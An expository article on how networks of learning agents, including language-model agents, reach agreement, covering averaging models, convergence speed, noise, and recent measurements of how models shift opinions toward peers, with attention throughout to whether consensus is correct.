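# Agreement among learning agents: when it forms and whether it is correct

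## What it means for agents to agree, and to be right

Consensus is a state in which all or nearly all members of a group hold the same answer, opinion or goal. Control engineers study it in fleets of vehicles, computer scientists in networked databases, physicists in magnets, and philosophers in language and money. These literatures overlap less than one might expect. Baronchelli (2017), in *The Emergence of Consensus*, compares two reviews of how social norms evolve and finds that they share no references. More recently, the subject has grown to include groups of programs that learn, such as neural networks that train on one another's outputs, or language models that see each other's answers before giving their own. Anyone who runs such a group wants to know whether it will agree, on what, and whether what it agrees on is right. The last question is the hardest, because a group can reach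 agreement by a process that doesn't depend on whether its answer is right.

### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that holds an answer or a goal and can act on it, such as a person, a networked sensor or a computer program. A *learning agent* changes its answers, or the internal numbers that produce them (its parameters), in response to data or to what other agents tell it. Agents influence one another through links, which together form a *network*. An agent's *neighbours* are the agents it is linked to.

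*Coupling* is the influence that runs along those links, and *coupling strength* is how much an agent's next state depends on the states of the others. Suppose an agent estimates some quantity at 4, its only neighbour estimates it at 10, and the agent follows the rule

new estimate = own estimate + k × (neighbour's estimate − own estimate).

The number k is the coupling strength. At k = 0 the agent ignores its neighbour and stays at 4; at 0.1 it moves to 4.6; at 0.5 it moves to 7; at 1 it copies its neighbour and moves to 10. *Noise* is random variation in the agent's next state that neither its peers nor its own evidence explains. If the agent at k = 0.1 ends up at 4.3 one time and 4.8 another, with the same neighbour and the same evidence, the difference is noise. A language model that gives different answers to the same prompt is noisy in this sense.

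A *target* is the answer, value or goal that an agent or group is moving toward. A *correct target* matches a standard that does not depend on the group's agreement.

Agreement can be exact or approximate. In exact consensus, every agent holds the same value, x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. Machines that must choose between 0 and 1 can achieve this, but agents that adjust their values gradually usually only approach it. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) therefore defines reaching consensus as convergence to a common value over unlimited time. Approximate consensus requires only that the differences fall below some tolerance. Ren and Atkins, writing about teams of cooperating machines, ask for a "sufficiently common value", and what is sufficient depends on the task. Two drones whose altitude estimates differ by a metre can map a field together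 but should not try to dock.

In statistical consensus, the group's level of agreement holds steady even though individual agents may change their answers. At any moment, 97 agents in 100 might hold the same answer, but which three disagree keeps changing. If every agent has some standing chance of switching at random, unanimity will eventually break, so statistical consensus is the most the group can sustain. Baronchelli's definition of global consensus allows for this by requiring agreement only among most of the population. He distinguishes it from local consensus, which is agreement between neighbours. In simulations where agents on a grid try to settle on a name for something, neighbours agree quickly while distant regions settle on different names. Anyone who samples a group in one place could therefore mistake local consensus for global consensus.

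### A group that agrees and is wrong

Three agents estimate the length of a rod whose true length is 10. They start at 10, 4 and 6, exchange views, and settle on 6. (The plain average of the starting estimates is 6.67; the agents end elsewhere because they give one another unequal weight.)

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between two agents | 6 | 0 |
| Agents with the right answer | 1 | 0 |
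| Average distance from the truth | 3.33 | 4 |
| Average squared distance from the truth | 17.3 | 16 |

The agents now agree completely, but the one that had the length right has given up its correct estimate. Whether the group as a whole became less accurate depends on how error is measured. Squaring the errors gives the early estimate of 4 enough weight to make the end state look slightly better, though the group is still wrong by any measure. An observer who saw only the final estimates of 6, 6, 6 could not detect the mistake, because a group that had correctly measured a rod of length 6 would look the same. The rod affected the outcome only through the starting estimates, since no agent measured it again once they began to talk.

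Olfati-Saber and colleagues distinguish unconstrained problems, in which all agents need only end in the same state, from constrained problems, in which they must all end at the value of a specified function of their starting states, such as the average. The three agents solved the unconstrained problem but not the constrained one for the average, which would have given them 6.67, also a wrong answer. The gap between agreement and correctness is clearer when exactly one agent in a connected group never changes its view, because the others then converge on whatever it holds. The mathematics of convergence is the same whether that agent is fixed at 10, which makes the group right, or at 4, which makes it wrong by 6.

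Control engineers call the unconstrained problem "the alignment problem". AI safety researchers use *alignment* to mean nearly the opposite, a match between a system's goals and what people intend, so a reader of both literatures can easily mistake a theorem about one for a result about the other.

### Facts, intended goals and conventions

The rod's length is a fact that can be measured with a ruler and doesn't change with discussion. Agents are correct about it if their belief matches the actual length.

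Other groups are trying to reach a *goal that some principal intended*, a principal being the person or organisation an agent acts for. Suppose a hospital manager tells three software agents to shorten a waiting list, and they all agree to remove every patient who misses one phone call. The list shrinks, but the manager wanted people treated sooner. Here too there is a right answer, which depends on what the manager meant. The agents can learn this only from evidence, mainly her words, which may be incomplete. She can also change her mind, so the right answer can change, unlike the length of a rod. If she understands what she is approving, her approval counts towards whether the agents are right in a way that their agreement with one another does not.

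A *convention* has no right answer of this kind. The standard account is the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) illustrates it with two people who want to have dinner together and do not care whether they go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not. On Lewis's analysis, a regular pattern of behaviour is a convention when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, and everyone prefers full conformity so long as nearly everyone conforms. It must also be true that some incompatible pattern would have served on the same terms, and all of this must be common knowledge in the group. Driving on the right satisfies these conditions, and so would driving on the left. Because neither side is more correct than the other, drivers can fail only by not agreeing on one.

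Payoffs can bring an outside standard back in. In the stag hunt, an example that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters who both go after stag get 2 each, a lone stag hunter gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 1 whatever the other does. Two hunters who have settled on hare agree perfectly and take home half of what they could have had. Neither is mistaken about any fact, yet there is a plain sense in which their settled habit is the worse one. (It also fails Lewis's test for a convention, as the philosopher Seumas Miller points out, since a hare hunter has no reason to want company.)

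Whether agreement is enough also depends on who counts as part of the group. If three self-driving cars in Britain agree among themselves to keep to the right, they will still hit oncoming traffic. The side of the road is a convention for the British population as a whole, but the three cars have to treat it as a fact about other people's behaviour. Some targets are also partly conventional and partly not. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, measures arbitrariness by how likely a given outcome was to emerge, and concludes that almost everything is at least a little conventional. Someone judging a group's agreement may therefore have to ask which parts of the answer were open to choice.

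### Could agreement make an answer true?

The argument so far has assumed that truth and agreement are different things. Some philosophers deny this, either in general or for certain subjects. The crudest version of their view, the bare *consensus theory of truth*, holds that a statement is true simply because people generally accept it. Hardly any philosopher of note defends this version, since it would make a forced consensus as good as a free one and imply that a unanimous community cannot be mistaken. More careful versions are easier to defend.

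Money is the easiest example, since a banknote has value only because people are collectively willing to accept it. Property seems to work the same way, yet "I own this house" is still true or false like any other statement. The philosopher Gilbert Harman extends the idea to morality. He holds that moral truths result from social convention and are relative to it, so when a society converges on a moral code, there is no further moral fact for the code to match. A reader who finds this plausible will treat many questions of value as matters of convention and expect less from any search for the correct answers to them.

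For ordinary factual questions, the most influential proposal comes from Charles Sanders Peirce, the nineteenth-century founder of pragmatism. He asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true, and answered that a true belief will stand up to all further investigation, so that all who investigate are bound to agree on it in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) explains that Peirce meant the result inquiry would reach if it could go on indefinitely, not actual unanimity. Legg argues that this makes his account more objectivist than those of other pragmatists. A century later, Richard Rorty went much further and suggested that a true statement is one that our peers, other things being equal, will "let us get away with saying", a phrase he admitted was provocative. Hilary Putnam took a middle position, identifying truth with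 what one could justifiably assert under ideal conditions. He later moved away from this view, partly because people inside a theory have no good way to tell whether their conditions are ideal.

Huw Price and Cheryl Misak, two more recent pragmatists, give a reason not to equate truth with acceptance by one's peers. Two people can disagree even though both are sincere and have decent evidence, so that neither has broken a rule of honesty or justification. If their statements had no further standard to meet, Price argues, their opinions would simply differ and nothing would need resolving. Likewise, the agents that began at 10 and at 4 had something to argue about only because the rod has a length.

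None of the stronger versions implies that a small group is right as soon as its members agree. Peirce's community includes everyone who ever investigates, and it can always measure the rod again. The value of money depends on a whole economy, so three traders who agree that a forged note is good have all been fooled. Rorty's formula comes closest to letting a group's own agreement make it right, but other peers may still reject the claim. On nearly every view that philosophers have defended, then, whether a particular group is right at a particular moment depends on a standard outside the group, except when the agreement is a pure convention among its own members.

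### Agreement, validity, termination

Computer scientists met a practical version of the problem when they wrote protocols for machines that must act as one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), describe the case of a database spread over several machines, all of which must either install a transaction's results or discard them. A protocol for such a task has to satisfy three conditions. *Agreement* means that no two machines decide on different values. *Termination* means that every machine eventually decides. *Validity* restricts which decisions are admissible, given what the machines proposed at the outset. (The conditions bind only machines that work properly, which this literature calls "correct". The word there has nothing to do with holding a true answer.)

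Each condition rules out a trivial way of satisfying the other two. Without termination, machines that never decide anything would qualify. Without agreement, each machine could output its own proposal and stop. Without validity, every machine could output 0 whatever it had been told. Machines following that last protocol agree and finish at once, but the protocol is useless because, if 0 means "discard", the database never records anything. Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *On the Validity of Consensus*, call such an algorithm vacuous. To exclude it, validity must make the output depend on the inputs.

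Validity conditions vary in strictness. Fischer and colleagues require only that both 0 and 1 be possible outcomes, a condition so weak that a protocol could meet it by always deciding the opposite of what the first machine proposed. This suited their purpose, which was to prove that even under so weak a condition, no protocol can guarantee a decision when messages can take arbitrarily long and a single machine may fail without warning. *Agreement in Directed Dynamic Networks* (2012) is stricter and requires the machines to decide on a value that one of them proposed. Civit and colleagues treat validity in general as a function that assigns a set of admissible decisions to every set of starting proposals, and they collect several variants. Under *strong validity*, if all the working machines propose the same value, the decision must be that value. *Convex-hull validity* requires the decision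 to lie within the range of the working machines' proposals.

The rod example shows that these conditions guarantee little about correctness. When the agents propose 10, 4 and 6, strong validity allows any number, because the proposals differ. The rule that someone must have proposed the value allows 4, 6 and 10, and convex-hull validity allows everything from 4 to 10. All three conditions allow the wrong answer, 6. If all three agents had started at 6, each condition would have *required* them to decide on 6, even though it is not the true length. Validity relates the output to the machines' inputs, whether or not those inputs are true. *External validity*, which blockchain systems use, is closer to an outside standard. It requires the decision to pass a predetermined test, for example that nobody spends the same coin twice. This works because the machines can run the test themselves, and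 many questions have no such test.

Learning agents also fit the termination condition poorly. *Topological Characterization of Stabilizing Consensus* (2024) contrasts terminating consensus, in which decisions are irrevocable, with stabilizing consensus, which drops this requirement. Agents that keep learning are closer to the stabilizing kind because any of them may later revise its answer, so unanimity at one moment does not show that the group has finished.

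### The question for mutual alignment

*Mutual alignment* is the proposal that agents, which may include humans, align one another's goals by interacting. Part of its appeal is that no single party has to start with the authoritative version of those goals.

The strength of that appeal depends on the kind of target. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025), a human and a machine build a shared system of signs, and neither side's proposals count as authoritative. Signs are largely conventional, so little is lost by having no authority. But when the target is a goal that some principal intended, the agents can compromise with each other and all be wrong. Measuring how fast or how fully they converge will not reveal the error. *Coupling Asymmetry Optimizes Collective Dynamics over Multiplex Networks* (2021), for instance, models a joint human-AI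 decision system and looks for the coupling that brings it to consensus fastest, which would be the same even if the consensus were mistaken. Any scheme of mutual alignment therefore has to explain whether the group would have reached a different consensus if the principal had intended something else, and how that difference in intention would have reached the group.

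## Predicting agreement when agents average one another's views

An agent at 4 that moves halfway toward a neighbour at 10 takes a weighted average of the two views. In a group of any size, each agent can follow the same rule by averaging the views it can see in every round, including its own, with a fixed weight on each. The statistician Morris DeGroot stated the general rule in 1974 as a way for experts to pool their probability estimates. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) describes his contribution as applying standard results about Markov processes (systems that jump at random from state to state) to a social setting. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, trace the idea back to the social psychologist French, who wanted to measure how much power each member of a group has over its final opinion.

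### The averaging rule

Let x(t) be the list of everyone's views after t rounds. DeGroot's model is

x(t+1) = W x(t),

where W is a square table of weights. The number in row i and column j is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's view. No weight is negative and every row adds up to 1, so each new view lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest view that the agent could see. The spread of views across the group can therefore never widen.

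The three agents that estimated the length of a rod followed this rule, with these weights:

| | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agents form a line. Agent 2 hears both of the others, while agents 1 and 3 hear only agent 2. In the first round agent 1 moves from 10 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and the rest follows in the same way:

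| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 6.8 | 5.92 | 5.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 6.45 | 5.98 | 5.58 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 6.01 | 6.00 | 5.99 | 0.02 |

A group that follows DeGroot's rule will reach consensus if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and if views do not cycle. For example, two agents that start at 10 and 4 and always adopt each other's view will swap views every round and never agree. When the first condition holds, views cannot cycle if at least one agent gives some weight to its own view.

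Proskurnikov and Tempo give the exact condition, which is slightly weaker. At least one agent's view must be able to reach all the others, and the agents whose views can do so must not keep trading views in a cycle. If two sets of agents each listen only to their own members, they will generally settle on two different answers. Whether the group agrees depends only on which weights are zero, though the sizes of the other weights affect what it agrees on.

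### Where the group ends up

To find the final value, look for a set of numbers π, one for each agent, that add up to 1 and satisfy πW = π. Multiply each agent's view by its number and add up the results. After one more round this total becomes

π·x(t+1) = π·W x(t) = π·x(t),

so it never changes. Once all the agents hold the same value c, the total is simply c, because the numbers in π add up to 1. The total was also π·x(0) at the start, and hence

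c = π₁x₁(0) + π₂x₂(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0).

Each πᵢ is agent i's *influence weight*, the share that its starting view has in the final value. For the three agents, the first column of W gives π₁ = 0.6π₁ + 0.2π₂, so π₂ is twice π₁. The third column likewise makes π₂ twice π₃. The influence weights are therefore 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the group ends at 10/4 + 4/2 + 6/4 = 6.

The equation πW = π also means that an agent's influence weight is the sum of its listeners' influence weights, each multiplied by the attention that listener gives it. Attention from an influential agent therefore adds more influence than the same attention from a marginal one. In French's version, every agent splits its attention equally among the views it can see. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate that this gives influence weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 on the same three-agent line, so a group that starts at 10, 4 and 6 would end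 at about 6.29.

None of this depends on how accurate the estimates are. Agent 2 counts double because of its place in the line, and it happened to have the worst estimate of the rod. An average of many independent estimates can be close to the truth if no agent has too large a share, but that also depends on the estimates, and the averaging rule is the same when they are bad. At the other extreme, a single fixed agent that reaches all the others has an influence weight of 1.

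### How fast the group gets there

The views in the three-agent example follow a formula with three parts:

x(t) = (6, 6, 6) + 2 × 0.6ᵗ × (1, 0, −1) + 2 × 0.2ᵗ × (1, −1, 1).

The first part is the final consensus. The other two are patterns of disagreement, or *modes*. In one mode the two end agents differ from each other, and in the other they both differ from the middle agent. Each mode keeps its shape and is multiplied by a constant factor each round. These factors, 0.6 and 0.2, are *eigenvalues* of W. In the first round the largest gap falls quickly, from 6 to 2.4, because both modes are shrinking. After that the faster-shrinking mode is nearly gone, and the gap is multiplied by 0.6 each round.

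The slowest mode therefore determines how long agreement takes. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, cites a result by Ding and colleagues that the time to settle grows as 1/log(1/|λ₂|), where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the slowest mode. A tenfold reduction in disagreement takes about 4.5 rounds when |λ₂| is 0.6 and about 229 rounds when it is 0.99.

Engineers often prefer a version in continuous time, in which each agent drifts toward its neighbours at a speed proportional to the differences between them:

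dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ − xᵢ).

Here aᵢⱼ is how strongly agent j influences agent i. The group then follows dx/dt = −Lx, where L is the *graph Laplacian*, a table that describes the network. If all links run both ways with strength 1, L has each agent's number of neighbours on its diagonal, −1 wherever two agents share a link, and 0 elsewhere. For three agents in a line, its rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1).

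The eigenvalues of this Laplacian are 0, 1 and 3, and a mode with eigenvalue μ decays as e^(−μt). The mode with eigenvalue 0 is the one in which everyone holds the same view, so it does not decay. The second-smallest eigenvalue belongs to the disagreement that lasts longest, so it determines how fast the agents reach agreement. If it is also 0, some disagreement never decays, which happens when the network consists of two parts with no link between them. Engineers therefore call this eigenvalue the network's *algebraic connectivity*. Joining the two ends of the three-agent line raises it from 1 to 3. It is only about 0.004 in a ring of 100 agents, but 100 if all 100 agents hear one another.

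The arrangement of links can matter as much as their number. In *Ultrafast Consensus in Small-World Networks*, Olfati-Saber started from regular networks, in which agents hear only from nearby agents, and redirected some links to distant ones. This can raise the second eigenvalue a thousandfold or more without adding any links.

None of this affects the final value when links are equally strong in both directions. Olfati-Saber and colleagues show that such a group always ends at the plain average of its starting values, which for 10, 4 and 6 is 6.67. Closing the line into a triangle makes the agents converge to 6.67 three times as fast.

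### Networks that change

In most real groups, the links between members change over time. Vehicles move in and out of radio range, and an orchestrating program may pair software agents differently for every task. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, studied particles that all move at the same speed, where each repeatedly resets its heading to the average of its own and its current neighbours' headings. Simulations had shown such particles lining up without central direction, even as their neighbours changed. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that this happens if time can be divided into successive stretches of limited length such that the links that appear during each stretch would together connect the whole group, even if the network is never connected at any one moment.

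Their condition guarantees agreement, but agreement can also occur without it. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) notes that researchers have found only sufficient conditions for the general case. In one result it presents, two agents are linked in a graph if they keep interacting indefinitely, and opinions reach consensus within each connected component of that graph.

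When links change over time, the final value can also depend on the order of events. Suppose two agents hold 10 and 4. If the first copies the second and the second then copies the first, both end at 4. In the reverse order, both end at 10. Knowing the starting views and how often each agent listened to the other is therefore not enough to predict the final value.

### Noise

So far the agents have averaged perfectly. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, add an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ² to every agent's view in every round, and assume that any two agents give each other equal weight. Each mode of disagreement then shrinks by its factor λ and picks up fresh noise. When its variance V has settled, shrinkage and noise must balance, so that V = λ²V + σ², or

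V = σ² / (1 − λ²).

The group never agrees exactly, but its disagreement stays bounded. Summing the variances of all the modes gives the expected total of the agents' squared distances from the group's average. That total is smallest when every λ is near 0. A mode with λ = 0.99 has about fifty times the variance of the noise, so a badly connected group disagrees more in the long run, as well as converging more slowly.

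The average of the whole group behaves differently. It corresponds to λ = 1, so nothing pulls it back, and it wanders as a random walk. Its variance after t rounds is σ²t/n for a group of n agents. (Xiao and colleagues print t for σ = 1, but the average of n independent errors of variance 1 has variance 1/n.)

In a symmetric version of the three-agent line, with rows (0.6, 0.4, 0), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the disagreement modes have λ = 0.6 and λ = −0.2. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, each agent typically stays within about 0.09 of the group's average, however long the process runs. But the average, which starts at 6.67, has typically moved by about 0.6 after 100 rounds and 5.8 after 10,000. By then the agents still agree closely, but their shared value is almost unrelated to their initial estimates.

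Li and Zhang, in *Mean square average-consensus under measurement noises and fixed topologies*, study agents that receive their neighbours' views with noise. They reduce its effect by having agents gradually give less weight to what they receive, so that later errors have little effect. This doesn't help when the variation arises inside the agent, as it does in a language model, because the model keeps varying whatever weight it gives its neighbours. Where agents must choose between separate options and cannot settle on something in between, noise can prevent agreement altogether.

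### When averaging leaves the group divided

Agents may ignore views too far from their own. In the *bounded confidence* model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause (2002), each agent averages only the views within a fixed distance of its own. Suppose the three rod-measurers can all hear one another but ignore any estimate more than 3 away from their own. The agents at 4 and 6 meet at 5, and the agent at 10 stays where it is. If the tolerance is 4 instead, the agent at 6 takes both of the others into account. In the first round, the agent at 10 moves to 8, the agent at 4 to 5, and the agent at 6 to 6.67. In the second, all three settle on 6.56. The wider tolerance brings consensus, but the group loses its one correct estimate, 10.

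Some ties may also be hostile. In Claudio Altafini's 2013 model, opinions can be positive or negative, with zero as neutral, and an agent moves toward a friend's view and toward the opposite of an enemy's. Two enemies that start at 10 and 4 end at 3 and −3. A larger connected group also splits into two camps with equal and opposite views if all ties within each camp are friendly and all ties between them are hostile. If the group cannot be divided this way, for instance because two enemies share a friend, the agents reach a consensus at zero regardless of their initial views.

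In *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) use the category of fragmentation for bounded confidence and the category of polarization for models in which agents distance themselves from others. They define an opinion as a subjective view, as opposed to a statement that is true or false independently of anyone. This definition is sensible for their field, but it means that most of these models were not built to test whether the group is right.

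### Measuring how far language models move

Researchers usually have to guess the weights in W for people, but they can measure them for a language model by asking it the same question many times and changing only what a neighbour appears to have said. Yang (2026) does this in a June preprint, *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, using opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. Yang varies the neighbour's opinion across a grid and records the model's revised opinion. The slope of the revised opinion against the neighbour's is the *coupling gain*, which corresponds to k in the two-agent rule. Among five frontier models, the gain was lowest for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.15) and GPT-5.5 (0.18), and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.43).

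Rewording the prompt barely changed these numbers. An impersonal figure moved the models about as far as a neighbour's did (0.50 against 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.09 against 0.11 for Claude). The coupling gain therefore seems to measure how far a model shifts toward any figure it is shown, rather than a specifically social tendency.

Language models can also end up in agreement without averaging anything. If every copy of a model already holds that the Earth is round, a group of copies may return to that view whatever opinions the experimenter assigned them. Yang tests for this by starting the same group from several different average views. If the agents really average, the final average follows the starting average one for one, with a slope near 1. If the model's prior view takes over, the group finishes in the same place every time and the slope is near 0. In between, Yang's model gives

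final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p, with κ = η/(1 − γ),

where p is the view that the model holds on its own, η is the strength with which each agent returns to p in each round, and γ is the coupling gain. Coupling amplifies the prior, because agents that have moved toward p also pull their neighbours that way. With γ = 0.5, a pull of 0.1 per round accounts for a fifth of the final answer.

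On debatable claims, such as those about remote work or nuclear power, all four models tested faithfully averaged one another's views, and the group's average moved by no more than about 1.5 points. The models differed on settled facts. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude and groups of GPT-5.5 each moved about 46 points toward rejection, DeepSeek groups moved about 18, and groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash did not move.

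The claim that the Earth is flat belongs at the bottom of the scale, so the edge of the scale might have produced some of this effect. Yang ruled that out by testing facts whose values lie well inside the scale. When asked what percentage of the Earth's surface is water (about 71), groups of Qwen3.7 Max converged on the right answer from both above and below, with a slope of 0.00. For Gemini and DeepSeek the slope was 1.01, so their groups ended close to whatever average they had received.

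Yang uses these results to reinterpret a well-known experiment by Chuang and colleagues (2023), who simulated opinion dynamics with networks of language-model agents and attributed the resulting consensus to an inherent bias toward accuracy. Yang argues that this explanation conflates real averaging on debatable claims with the influence of a prior on settled facts, and that the prior's influence varies from model to model. Because the evidence comes from new runs with current models, it weakens the general explanation more than it shows what happened in the original runs.

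Yang calls a consensus "real" when it comes from averaging and an "artifact" when it comes from the prior. Those labels suit the study of social influence, but someone who wants correct answers may prefer the artifact. The Gemini groups averaged most faithfully, so they could not recover from a bad start. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups rejected the flat Earth because the models' training outweighed their assigned opinions. If that training had favored a false answer, they would have settled on it in the same way.

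### One neighbour is a poor guide to five

An averaging model can use the measured coupling gains to predict what a group will do. Yang tried this with groups of six agents that argued in ordinary prose, and the predicted ranking was backwards. The DeepSeek agents, which had yielded most to a single neighbour, kept their positions in a group, while the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, which had yielded least, converged. The final spread of opinions, on Yang's measure, was 3.0 points in the Claude group, 4.6 in the GPT-5.5 group, and between 59 and 76 in the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups.

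A different measurement did predict the outcome. Yang showed each model written arguments from a whole group, centred on a view different from the model's own, and recorded how far the model moved toward that view. Claude and GPT-5.5 moved about a fifth of the way, and the other three hardly moved. Across sixteen models, eleven of them with open weights, this *group coupling* correlated with the final spread at −0.70, so it accounts for about half of the variation. One model, Mixtral-8x22B, shifted readily in the test but did not converge.

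The evidence is weaker that models more strongly coupled to one neighbour are less strongly coupled to a group. Across the fifteen models for which Yang had both measurements, the rank correlation was −0.48, and a link that strong would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. The groups were also small, with six to ten agents, and ran for only a few rounds. But DeepSeek's gain was 0.43 toward one neighbour and near zero toward five, which simple averaging can't explain, because in DeGroot's model five neighbours that share a view pull at least as hard as one of them does. When agents received bare numbers instead of arguments, groups did pull harder than individuals, as averaging predicts. Claude's gain rose from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. A gain measured with one kind of message therefore may not hold for another.

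### Measuring the whole update rule

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measures the update rule without assuming its form. The study used eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than Yang's frontier models. Each agent's state was its *credence* in a proposition, or how probable it considered the proposition. Dhayalkar computed the credence from the probabilities the model assigned to all possible two-digit answers, which removes the noise of sampling a single answer.

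In each trial, the model saw a conversation in which it had already stated a credence, then read another participant's credence and gave a revised one. The trials used seven starting credences, seven peer credences, four wordings of the message and forty-five propositions. Together with control trials in which no peer spoke, they produced 73,080 measurements. Some propositions were true, some were popular myths, such as the claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and some were open questions.

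Under averaging, an agent's revised figure must lie between its own earlier figure and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates fell outside that range. This somewhat overstates how often the models departed from averaging. In a seventh of the trials the two figures were equal, so any change fell outside the range, and models often changed their figures even without input from a peer. Dhayalkar's stricter count, which includes only the updates that also went against this spontaneous drift, is 4% to 38%.

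Between 5% and 24% of the updates moved away from the peer, which no table of non-negative weights can reproduce. This seems to conflict with Yang, who found that none of the five frontier models backed away from an opponent, and that agents prompted to show confirmation bias merely held their positions. But the two studies used different models, and the moves away from the peer may have another cause. Suppose a model is told that it put 50% on a myth, hears a peer say 80%, and answers 20%. It may only be returning to what it would have said anyway. Negative weights are therefore weaker evidence of hostility between agents than they seem, though they are equally strong evidence against pure averaging.

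### The wrong destination

Dhayalkar then let groups of twelve real agents interact for eight rounds, and replayed the same encounters with an averaging rule in which each agent moved halfway toward its peer. The averaging rule was tolerable for a single step, with errors between 1.3 and 4 times those of a rule fitted to the measurements. He fixed the weight at one half in advance, so a fitted weight might have done better. Over a whole discussion, the averaging rule predicted the wrong final credence. When groups of Qwen2.5-3B discussed a false claim, their credence in it fell, but the rule predicted that it would stay near the group's starting average. No other constant weight would have corrected this, because two agents that move toward each other by equal fractions keep the same average.

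In that case the real group did better than averaging would have predicted, but groups of other models did worse. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B finished with average credences of 0.73 and 0.79 in false claims, compared with 0.14 for groups of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference comes from each model's *drift*, the average change in a pair's credence over one exchange. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, drifted upward by 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, so it was moving toward agreement with any claim it was given. Llama drifted up by 0.19 on true claims and down by 0.09 on false ones. Even a drift of 0.02 a round would take an average credence from 0.3 to certainty in 35 rounds if nothing slowed it down.

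To study larger groups, Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents that followed the fitted rules for thirty rounds, then regressed their final average view on their starting average, which is in effect Yang's check. The slope was close to zero for the two smallest models and for Llama, and between 0.17 and 0.49 for four of the others, so the starting views mattered little or only in part. Wording also changed the result. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average credence of 0.76 when peers stated their figures neutrally, and at 0.48 when peers stated the same figures with great confidence.

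The second eigenvalue of the network explained essentially none of the variation in the final average, hence the preprint's title. The title goes too far as a criticism of classical theory, because averaging with symmetric weights also predicts that the network has no effect on the final average. In that case, the second eigenvalue governs only the speed of convergence. The result still shows that a designer can't repair a model's drift by rewiring the group. In the experiments with real agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

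### What survives of the model

Averaging remains useful for predicting whether and how soon some groups will agree. Yang ran the two models that converged, Claude and GPT-5.5, on several networks. Their final spread was about 35 points on a ring where each agent heard two others, about 8 when each heard four, and no more than about 7 when everyone heard everyone. The networks' second eigenvalues predict the same order. Yang also found that each agent's new opinion depended mainly on its previous opinion and hardly on its first, as DeGroot assumed. In the *Friedkin–Johnsen* model, a variant of DeGroot's, agents instead keep returning to their original opinions, which preserves disagreement permanently. Models that barely change their opinions in a group will not reach agreement on any network.

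The formula for the final value needs more repair. Suppose that the three agents measuring the rod average as before, but that each also moves a tenth of the way toward some length p that it favours for reasons of its own:

x(t+1) = 0.9 W x(t) + 0.1 p.

Their influence-weighted average after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ × 6 + (1 − 0.9ᵗ) × p. If p is 10, the true length, the average reaches 8.6 after ten rounds and 9.8 after thirty. If p is 4, it reaches 4.7 and 4.1. Influence weights still describe the early rounds, but the starting views fade, and in the end even a weak pull decides the outcome. (Yang's formula for κ lets the starting views keep a permanent share because it assumes agents that stay anchored to them, which the agents that moved did not.)

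In both cases the disagreement shrinks each round to 0.54 of its previous size instead of 0.6, so a shared leaning makes the group agree slightly sooner, whether the leaning is toward or away from the truth. To predict where such a group will end up, one has to measure the model's view when it is alone, then run the group from several starting points with the same kind of messages and the same number of rounds as in actual use.

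## Finding how strong coupling must be to overcome noise

Agents that average one another's views stay close together under noise, because any positive coupling keeps pulling them back. A large group of agents that must choose between separate options settles on a majority only when coupling exceeds a threshold relative to noise. Below that threshold, the group stays near an even split however long it runs. Full agreement requires even stronger coupling than a majority does.

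### Why a majority needs a minimum coupling

Take a group in which every agent holds option A or option B. The *collective opinion*, m, is the number holding A minus the number holding B, divided by the size of the group. An even split is m = 0, a group with 70% for A has m = 0.4, and consensus on A is m = 1. At each step one agent, picked at random, looks at the group and chooses again. It picks A with probability

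P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The function tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and passes through zero. The number β is the *majority force*. At β = 0 the agent picks either option with equal probability, and when β is very large it follows even the slightest majority. The formula already includes noise, so β measures coupling relative to noise. A model that answers more erratically has a lower β even if it attends to its peers just as much.

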